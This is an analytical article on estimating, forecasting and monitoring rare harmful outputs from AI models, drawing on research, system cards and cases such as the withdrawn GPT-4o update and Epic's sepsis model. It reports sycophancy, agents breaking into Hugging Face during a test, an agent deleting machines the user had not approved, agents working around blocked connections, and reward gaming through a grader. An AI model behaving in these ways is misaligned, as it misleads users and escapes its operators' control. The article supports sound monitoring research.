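Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is much lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. In a smaller test with sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would produce a harmful reply more than half the time. The study's longest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the method's forecasts hold over that range.

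### Making rare outputs common and correcting for it

Importance sampling avoids some of this extrapolation. The analyst samples from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each result. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives reply x, q(x) is the probability that an altered model gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then

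estimate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x) over replies from the altered model

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful reply from the altered model has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 250 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

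The weights make the estimate correct on average, provided the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. If it produces some of them only rarely, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to individual prompts, using versions of five open models that they had made more likely to answer harmfully. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But they compared the two methods only on prompts for which 10,000 direct samples included at least one harmful reply, so the comparison can't confirm the method's lowest estimates, which went down to 5 in a trillion.

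The team's direct samples show that checking only one reply per request can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when the team sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one reply graded harmful. Grader errors could explain some of that increase, since a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 replies would be enough to flag 63% of requests. The grader was probably more accurate than that, because it flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

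*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often random prompts, rather than random replies, lead a small model to output a particular next token. The tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random prompts. Even in that sample, a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times on average. Importance sampling gave better estimates than fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating its tail.

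Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Neither method by itself shows how often a behaviour occurs in production. Angell and colleagues' method requires a model's weights and doesn't measure how often users send each prompt. Wu and Hilton used artificial prompts whose exact probabilities they knew, which nobody knows for real users' prompts.

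Williams and colleagues suggest a cruder version for future work, in which a developer oversamples risky conversations and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations are about chemistry, and the developer replays 50,000 of them along with 50,000 others. Five bad replies in the chemistry group would add 0.1 per 100,000 to the overall rate, but finding none in the other group would only bound that group's rate at 6 per 100,000. Oversampling therefore gives a precise overall rate only if the developer has good reason to think the behaviour hardly ever occurs outside the oversampled group.

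### When later prompts differ from the sampled ones

All these estimates apply to later use only if later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which the studies ensured by design. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same generator. Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But the pool contained 25 wordings of each request, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request on both sides. Holding out whole requests would have been a harder test.

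Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often random strings of text led models to write extremely long or repetitive replies. Using a different small model to generate the strings changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. The team warns that its figures do not estimate how often this happens in real use.

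Users who adapt to a model can make a rare failure much more common. Suppose one wording gets a harmful reply 14% of the time but makes up only 1 in 10 million prompts before release. It contributes 0.0014 harmful replies per 100,000 prompts. If users share the wording until it makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, it contributes 1.4 per 100,000, a thousand times as many. A forecast based on earlier prompts cannot account for this increase.

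New tools cause a different problem. If a model gains the ability to send payments, old conversations contain no opportunities to misuse that ability. Weighting can't help because the sample has no relevant cases. A developer needs new test scenarios and an estimate of how often similar situations will arise.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to include any prompt the model might receive. This can bound a behaviour's rate in deployment if the distribution includes each prompt often enough. For example, if every prompt is at least a thousandth as frequent in testing as in deployment, the deployment rate can be at most 1,000 times the test rate. The developer would then have to show a test rate below 1 in 100 million to guarantee a deployment rate below 1 in 100,000.

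### How to score a forecast of a very rare event

Suppose a developer forecasts one failure in 10 million responses and then finds none in a million. That result was 90% likely if the forecast was right and 37% likely if the true rate was ten times higher, so the Bayes factor in favour of the forecast is only about 2.5.

The developer can get a stronger test by waiting for more traffic or combining many behaviours. If it forecasts 50 behaviours at 1 in a million each, a million responses should contain about 50 cases in total. A total of 80 would be more than four standard deviations above the forecast, provided the cases are independent. But the total could be close to 50 even if individual forecasts were wrong, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

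A developer can also forecast a bound, such as a rate below 1 in a million. Four cases in a million responses would be strong evidence against it, since a count that high would occur less than 2% of the time if the bound were true. Confirming the bound takes about 3 million responses with no cases.

A third approach is to divide the rare event into more common stages. Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often their random prompts made Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, write at least 20,000 tokens. They took the 10% of prompts with the longest replies, generated variations that stayed above the same length, and repeated the process. The cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The probability is the product of the stages:

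0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The estimate took 3,700 replies. Direct sampling would have found about one case in that many. In four checks on more common events, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The team doesn't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

Dividing a forecast into stages can also make it easier to score. A developer could forecast how often an agent meets a blocked connection, how often it then looks for a way around the block, and how often it succeeds. Ordinary traffic may contain enough cases to check the early stages, even if no agent ever gets through. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of how often the harm occurs, but this estimate is too low if the agent can cause the same harm by another route.

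When researchers know the true probability, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments, they can score an estimate directly. Wu and Hilton used

loss = truth / estimate − ln(truth / estimate) − 1

A tenfold underestimate has a loss of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate has a loss of 1.4. For rare events, NLL instead penalises overestimates more. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling can give zero if it finds no prompt that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton therefore used the known true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them.

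Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Their alternative score stays finite when the estimate is zero, and it lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They compared two methods that use a model's internal activity. When the score penalised both errors about equally, their own method, which splits the event into stages, did better on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

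## What observation after release has shown

After release, a developer can count failures instead of predicting them by extrapolation. But the count can only show that a forecast was wrong if someone made one. OpenAI apparently made no forecast for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, offline tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly flagged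 sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before it released the update, and its account gives no predicted rate. The company says it expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which was wrong but too vague to score. The account also gives no rate of sycophancy after release, so the size of the error is unknown.

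The A/B tests may have accurately measured whether users liked the responses, but people can like flattery. OpenAI also suspects that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. If so, users' preference for agreeable answers both helped cause the problem and made the test results look good.

### GPT-5's sycophancy offline and in use

By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring sycophancy offline and in real traffic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives offline scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for gpt-5-main (the faster GPT-5 model) and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

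OpenAI did not present the offline scores as a forecast of the production result, but they would have been a fairly good one. The offline score fell to 36% of its old level, and the production rates fell to 31% and 25% of theirs, so the forecast would have been off by factors of about 1.2 and 1.4.

This is weak evidence that the offline test predicts production rates. Like Challenging Prompts, the test uses prompts that could provoke the behaviour. It also scores the degree of sycophancy instead of counting cases, so its scores may not fall in proportion to the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to produce answers that the grader scores well. The company calls the production figures preliminary and gives no uncertainty intervals for them.

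### A hospital model with a published figure

An older case has both a figure from the developer and an independent measurement. Epic, a US medical-records company, supplies hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the model's fact sheet gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

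Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. Roughly 2,700 of the stays (about 7%) involved sepsis, so chance can't explain a gap of at least 0.13 from the developer's figure.

Epic's figure was a claim about performance on earlier data, not a dated forecast for Michigan. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would still have had good reason to treat the fact sheet as a forecast.

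Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital must do before using the model, and had set the alert threshold so low that it produced extra false alarms. A company spokesperson added, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC covers all possible thresholds. Skipping the tuning could explain it only if tuning would have changed how the model ranks patients.

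Differences in measurement probably matter more. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's senior author said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Wong and colleagues also excluded scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened. Without that exclusion, a model can appear to predict sepsis when its scores reflect treatment that a doctor has already started. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than chance when limited to data from before patients received tests or treatment.

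Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train this version on local data, using an international consensus definition of sepsis. These changes address the criticisms about tuning and billing codes, though the criticisms may not have prompted them. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92.

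The same study found that the new version produced many alerts, few of them correct. A model with a high AUC can still do this when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 7% of patients have sepsis, and the model flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. Out of 100 patients, it would flag about 6 with sepsis and 19 without, so about a quarter of its alerts would be correct.

The model's performance also depends on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. Michigan's 0.63 is near the middle of that range, and Epic's own figures are at the top. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A developer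 who knew this could have forecast a different AUC for each hospital.

### Why incident reports cannot show a miss

Suppose a developer forecasts 10 bad responses per 100,000, and users post 500 examples online in a week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so one post per million users would produce that many examples. Outsiders seldom know how many responses a model has given. If it gave a billion that week, the forecast would imply 100,000 bad ones, and the 500 examples could be a small sample of what the developer expected.

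Reports also depend on what people notice and care about. A shocking answer spreads quickly, but a user may believe a plausible falsehood and so not report it. Publicity can change the share of cases that people report. If that share rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the number of reports rises tenfold even though the model hasn't changed.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to derive a rate even after a detailed investigation. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, or 58%, had joined the attack. But the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so their decisions were far from independent, and the attack is closer to one event than to 700. Calculating a rate of break-ins per evaluation would also require counting the comparable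 evaluations without a break-in, and comparing that rate with a forecast would require OpenAI to have stated one beforehand. The incident is serious evidence about what such agents can do, but it happened during a test, so it can't show that a released model did worse than forecast.

Incident reports can disprove a forecast if the number of uses is known, because confirmed cases set a minimum for the failure rate. If investigators confirm 500 bad responses among a million, the rate is at least 50 per 100,000, however many cases went unreported. Reports can also reveal a failure that nobody was measuring, as user feedback did for GPT-4o.

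### Checking a forecast as the data arrive

A developer can avoid the problems of incident reports by grading a random sample of production traffic, but checking the results repeatedly will produce too many false alarms. Suppose the forecast of 10 per 100,000 is exactly right, and the developer tests it after every 10,000 responses, raising an alarm if the chance of a count at least that high was 5% or less. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 11% over ten checks, and it approaches certainty if the checks continue.

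In a more extreme case, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a common way of monitoring an AI grader, in which a team reruns a standard significance test on the latest results every time a new one arrives. With the usual 5% threshold, the test raised alarms in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% from another, although nothing had changed.

A likelihood-ratio process solves this problem. The developer picks a rival rate in advance, here 20 per 100,000, and tracks the Bayes factor in its favour as the evidence against the forecast. With p for the forecast, q for the rival rate, and K bad responses among N,

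evidence = (q / p)^K × ((1 − q) / (1 − p))^(N − K)

The evidence starts at 1. Each bad response doubles it, and each harmless one reduces it by about 0.01%. The developer raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm (20 for α = 0.05).

If the forecast is right, the next response multiplies the evidence on average by

p × (q / p) + (1 − p) × ((1 − q) / (1 − p)) = q + (1 − q) = 1

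The evidence therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise stopping at $20 would leave the gambler with more than $1 on average. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the developer checks the evidence and however long the monitoring lasts.

Now suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000. The average growth in the logarithm of the evidence, which is the forecast's excess NLL, is

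growth per response = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

= 0.0002 × 0.693 − 0.0001 = 0.0000386

The alarm level is ln(20), or 3.00. If the evidence grows at its average rate, it reaches that level after about 78,000 responses. By then the developer should have seen about 16 bad responses, compared with the 8 implied by the forecast.

The time to an alarm varies widely by chance. Half of such monitors would raise an alarm within about 61,000 responses, and 73% would do so within 100,000. A single test planned for exactly 100,000 responses would detect the doubling 84% of the time. The monitor has less power at that point, but it can raise an alarm earlier and can keep running afterward.

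The choice of rival rate also affects which errors the monitor can detect and how quickly. With the rival set at 20, and evidence growing at its average rate, the monitor would need about 17,000 responses to detect a true rate of 40 and about 750,000 to detect a true rate of 15. If the true rate is below about 14.4, the evidence tends to shrink, so the monitor would probably never detect the error. The developer can run several processes with different rival rates and raise an alarm when their average evidence reaches 20. The average is still a fair game, so the limit on false alarms holds.

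The guarantee fails if responses are dependent in a way that the forecast ignores. Suppose bad responses come in bunches of ten, but their overall rate matches the forecast. A single bunch doubles the evidence ten times, multiplying it by 1,024. The chance that a bunch arrives within the first 39,000 responses and sets off a false alarm is about one in three. Sampling only one response per user would avoid this if each bunch comes from one user.

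### What published monitoring methods assume

The fixed-rival process is related to Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which requires the analyst to know the probability distributions being compared. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that works without this knowledge. It calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate before release and a lower bound on its error rate in use. The lower bound remains valid however often the developer checks it. The method raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the developer has chosen.

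In one simulation, the upper bound calculated from 1,000 labelled examples from before release was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. If the measured rate was 20%, the method would raise an alarm only once the lower bound on the error rate in use passed 27.5%. The tolerance prevents the alarms over trivial forecast errors that a single-number forecast would eventually cause.

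Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that the loss (the penalty for each error) has a maximum, that the data points are independent, and that someone supplies the true labels, possibly after a delay. The distribution of the data can change after release, but the method then tracks the average error rate since release, so a long period with few errors can hide a recent increase. For example, if a model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 responses for the first 900,000 responses and 20 times per 100,000 for the next 100,000, the average is 11 per 100,000.

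In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test whether the risk exceeds a fixed limit at any moment. They use a betting process like the one above, but the size of each bet can depend on earlier results. They assume that the loss is bounded and that a true label arrives after every decision, but they assume nothing about how conditions change.

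A process that targets the current rate can still react slowly to a late change. After 100,000 responses at the forecast rate, the evidence in the worked example has typically shrunk to about a twentieth of its starting value. If the true rate then doubles, the alarm takes about 157,000 more responses, assuming the evidence grows at its average rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every point and raise an alarm when any test does. The guarantee is then that the average time before a false alarm is at least 1/α. With α = 0.05 and a new test at every response, that minimum is 20 responses. Raising it to a million requires α = 0.000001, and detecting the doubling then takes about 358,000 responses.

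*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels, which are expensive, with many labels from another model. The true labels correct the other model's bias, so the method needs no assumption about that model's accuracy, though it still requires independent data and a bounded loss. In one test, the team monitored a small language model with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step, and began giving it harder questions at step 200. The language model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, slightly earlier than with true labels alone (about step 530). The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

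These methods work better for common errors than for rare misbehaviour. If a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, a person labelling one response per step would see it only about once in 10,000 steps, so developers have to rely largely on AI graders for rare behaviours.

Timans and colleagues test against a fixed limit, while *Tracking the risk* and its 2026 successor test for a rise from an earlier error rate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) is a closer match for a forecast stated as a range, because it checks observations against a model that can allow several distributions. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm under any process consistent with that model.

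### When the system or its users change

An alarm shows that the data no longer fit the forecast, but not why. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that prompts, users, the documents a model searches and the model itself can all change after release. Some variation is ordinary. In the GPT-5 series, misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week than from one model to the next.

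A patch can make an accurate forecast look wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October reduced undesired responses to users in distress by 65–80% compared with the version of 15 August, eight days after GPT-5's release. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts 100 such responses per 100,000, and a patch removes 65% of them halfway through the measurement window. The average will be 67.5 per 100,000, and the developer will seem to have overestimated the rate by a factor of about 1.5. The forecast should name a version of the model, and the evaluator should count the responses from each version separately.

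When safeguards outside the model block some of its responses, the developer also has to distinguish what the model produces from what users see. If a model produces 10 bad responses per 100,000 and a filter blocks six of them, users see four. A forecast of 10 would be accurate for the model but too high for the product. To check both, the developer has to record the model's original response as well as what the user received.

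The people a system serves can change just as much. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, reports that alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped at the start of the pandemic, even though cancelling planned operations had left hospitals with fewer patients. A forecast of alert numbers based on the previous year would have failed because the mix of patients had changed.

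A patch and a simultaneous change in users can offset each other's effects. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave 5 bad responses per 100,000 about work and 30 per 100,000 about personal troubles. Personal troubles made up 20% of its responses, so the overall rate was 10 per 100,000. Suppose that share doubles to 40%, and a patch cuts the rate for personal troubles from 30 to 20. The overall rate is then 11, so a forecast of 10 would look accurate despite both changes.

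| Order of calculation | Effect of the change in users | Effect of the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users first, then patch | +5 | −4 | +1 |
| Patch first, then users | +3 | −2 | +1 |

The patch has a larger effect when more users discuss personal troubles, so no single figure for its effect is correct. The developer can publish both calculations or state which mix of users it assumes.

Random assignment is a better way to isolate a patch's effect. If the developer gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users during the same week, differences in season, news and types of user should largely cancel out. OpenAI's early GPT-5 tests used this kind of comparison. The GPT-4o withdrawal shows how hard it is to identify causes without it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused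 the sycophancy. OpenAI then changed the standing instructions and began restoring the old model within about a day, so a later fall in complaints could not show how much each step had helped.

The grader may also have changed, especially if another company runs it and updates it without notice. To check for this, Li sets aside a fixed collection of responses that people have already labelled and has the grader rescore them throughout the monitoring. A change in the product can't affect these responses, so a shift in their scores suggests that the grader has changed. One betting process monitors the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels, and another monitors the product. If the grader's alarm comes first, or soon after the product's, the method attributes the change to the grader.

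Li tested the method by giving a grader stricter instructions. With 200 labelled responses, one of them rescored after every five new items, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 120 on another. The method can fail when too few responses are rescored. In a separate test with an artificial shift in the grader's scores, Li used 50 labelled responses and rescored one after every 20 items. The method then wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the distorted scores set off the product's alarm before the grader's.

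In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product had deteriorated as well. The method still attributed the problem to the grader alone in 53 of those 60 runs on the first dataset and in all 60 on the other. Li designed it to do so because a changed grader makes the product's alarm unreliable. A developer who gets that result still has to restore the old grader or recalibrate the new one, then measure the product again.

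## Which forecasts developers publish, and who can check them

Between March and September 2026, OpenAI published four system cards with forecasts of how often each new model would misbehave. Outsiders can do little to check these forecasts, because OpenAI chooses which quantities to forecast, holds the conversations and grades the results. It later published actual rates for GPT-5.4, but decided it could not fairly check its forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5.

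| Model | Card published | Example of a forecast | Material replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 46.6 harassing responses per 100,000 | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | About 56 per 100,000 | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | About 8.6 per 100,000 | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | About 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol | OpenAI employees' coding tasks |

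### How the first published forecasts turned out

In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI forecast the rates of 11 kinds of harmful content and expected its forecasts to be too high. Ten of the 11 were instead lower than the rates Williams and colleagues later reported. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.9.

The comparison is imperfect because the two documents give different rates of sexual content for GPT-5.2, 59.5 per 100,000 in the card and 88.7 in the later document. Their harassment rates for the model are almost the same. OpenAI evidently changed something about the measurement, so part of the apparent forecasting error on sexual content may come from that change.

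Comparing changes within each document avoids some of this problem. For emotional reliance, the card implied that the rate would fall about 40% from GPT-5.2's, but it rose to 2.5 times its old level. The card predicted the right direction for only four of the 11 behaviours. It forecast eight falls and three rises, but eight rates rose and three fell.

This probably happened because OpenAI compared a replay of the new model with what appear to be real rates of misbehaviour for the old one. If replays tend to understate misbehaviour, almost any new model will look like an improvement. The study's later forecasts, which compared one replay with another, predicted the direction of change much better.

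OpenAI concluded in the card that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to produce "very significant increases" in misbehaviour. The rate of hate then more than doubled and the rate of extremism rose about fivefold, though both remained rare. Nobody can tell whether the conclusion was wrong, because OpenAI didn't say how large an increase would count as "very significant".

### Why later forecasts are harder to check

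OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056% of responses would violate the harassment policy without other safeguards. It described the method as experimental and said the estimates sometimes had "significant biases". OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms for fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than the other.

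Those warnings were fair, but the forecasts still needed a follow-up. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its simulation pipeline had changed too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's actual rates, and promised to prioritize such checks in future. A new way of simulating replies can't change how often the released model misbehaved, so the obstacle was presumably a change in how OpenAI samples or grades conversations. If OpenAI had saved April's graders and sampling rules, it could have applied them to GPT-5.5's real traffic and scored the old forecasts.

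The harassment forecasts in the two cards must be on different scales, so readers who compare them could wrongly infer a sixfold improvement. The forecast was 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for Sol, but when OpenAI simulated both models with the new pipeline, it found no significant change in harassment. A real fall from 56 to 8.6 would have been obvious in a sample of 100,000 responses.

OpenAI predicted that Sol would produce 40% more sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of responses, up from 0.05%) and roughly 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. These predictions are specific enough to test, but OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of comparisons. If the models were identical, up to two of 20 behaviours would pass that threshold by chance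 on average.

The GPT-5.6 card does include a useful check of the simulator, a replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations like the one that Williams and colleagues ran for GPT-5.4. If the simulator is perfect, chance should keep the factor error below the following value about 90% of the time:

largest factor expected from chance = e^(1.645 × √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂))

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of cases in the real and simulated samples. With 20 cases in each, the limit is 1.7×, and with 200 in each it is 1.2×. The median error for harmful content was 1.2×, and OpenAI found the errors in that category mostly consistent with chance. The median for misaligned behaviour was 1.5×, and several of those errors were too large to be due to chance. This test can reveal a faulty simulator, but it doesn't measure the effect of new users and new kinds of request, so it can't replace a comparison with Sol's own rates.

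Scores on fixed tests have changed between cards too. In March, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers to 7.7% of its difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in April it reported 0.7%. GPT-5.4's score on HealthBench, the test of health answers, was 62.6 in March and 55.7 in April, before any adjustment for length. OpenAI had updated the test software, and the answers in the later results were much shorter. Whether a forecast of 60 was too low or too high would depend on which month's score was used to check it.

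The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from difficult prompts to estimates for real traffic, but complained that many measurements are incompatible with those in past cards. Measurements can also differ in reasoning effort. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest settings, because they cover the vast majority of use, and abilities at the highest, to get an upper bound. Both choices are sensible, but a safety forecast made at low effort gives little information about safety at high effort.

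### Forecasts about OpenAI's own employees

OpenAI also forecasts how its coding agents will behave inside the company. It rates each misaligned action from 0 to 4, where 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. For GPT-5.5, the simulated rate of severity 3 actions was 0.01%, the same as for GPT-5.4. OpenAI predicted a rise for Sol and reports that monitoring of real internal use showed increases "of similar magnitude".

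In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote machines. Sol couldn't find them under the names the user gave, so it chose three others without the user's approval and stopped the programs running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

The agreement between simulation and monitoring is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test on a model that nobody had used yet, because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' work with an almost finished version of Sol. The simulator was also less convincing than it was for GPT-5.5. The judge in OpenAI's realism test mistook the simulated ending of a task for the real one 42% of the time, down from 47.5%.

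The Astra forecast also concerns employees' coding work. In the system card, OpenAI cautions that such results are most useful for judging internal risk and don't directly measure safety for customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for the public, cites the result as evidence that Astra is better aligned but omits that caution. Customers can't test the forecast against their own use of Astra, because the forecast covers different users and tasks.

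### Testing the forecaster

Chan proposed a way to find out whether a developer understands its model without waiting for production data. In his "prediction evaluation", someone who has seen one set of test results must predict the results of another. He illustrates it with an imaginary licensing system:

1. The developer gives a regulator the model and its initial test results.
2. The regulator builds a second set of tests on the same kind of task, with more varied inputs.
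3. The developer's staff work in a monitored place where they can't run those tests.
4. The regulator describes each test, and the staff predict whether the model will succeed.
5. A judge, here the regulator, compares the predictions with the results.

The second set could give the model different tools or cover different chemical weapons. The regulator could also limit what the staff know about the tests, how much they can use the model, and how much time or computing power they have. Chan warns against limits so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model. If the staff receive only a vague description, they may misjudge the tests and fail even though they understand the model.

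If the developer predicts poorly, the regulator could ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve. Chan suggests that accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions would show poor understanding. But if a model succeeds on 90% of the tests, anyone can score 90% by always predicting success. To solve this problem, the regulator could compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. The developer should predict better than the control group.

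The regulator would need many tests to tell whether the developer predicts better than the control group. Suppose the developer predicts 80 of 100 results correctly and the control group 74. Only the developer is right on 16 tests, and only the control group is right on 10. If the two were equally skilled, the developer would be right on at least 16 of those 26 tests about 16% of the time. With 1,000 independent tests and the same proportions, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

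The first of Chan's two objections to his own idea is that a developer could run more tests instead. If the model also behaves safely on those, the developer may be justified in releasing it, even if some results were surprising. This objection is persuasive when the tests cover nearly everything users will do, or when the worry is one specific danger that a few more tests could settle. But general-purpose models face far more situations than anyone can test, and a developer that is often surprised by new tests has reason to expect surprises after release. Writing down predictions for tests it was going to run anyway would also take little work, since most of the effort is in the supervised version, with hidden tests and a judge.

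The second objection is that developers may not differ enough in accuracy to be worth measuring separately. If they all predict equally badly, one general study would be enough to establish that. So far, errors in benchmark forecasts have ranged from less than a point to 88 points across methods and tasks. But we can't tell whether some developers are consistently more accurate than others, because they haven't predicted the same tests under the same conditions. A low-stakes trial with several developers would answer that question before any regulator relied on the scores.

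Chan's proposal focuses on predicting how a model will act rather than which situations it will encounter. A developer could correctly predict the result of every hidden test and still misjudge how many people will ask its chatbot for companionship.

### Incentives to publish a misleading forecast

As Chan warned, penalising underestimates of harm encourages developers to forecast high. Suppose a regulator charges $9 for every case above the forecast and $1 for every case below it. Raising the forecast by one case saves $9 if the outcome is higher and costs $1 if it is lower, so the expected charge is lowest when the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast. A developer that considers every rate from 10 to 30 per 100,000 equally likely would publish 28, though it expects 20 on average.

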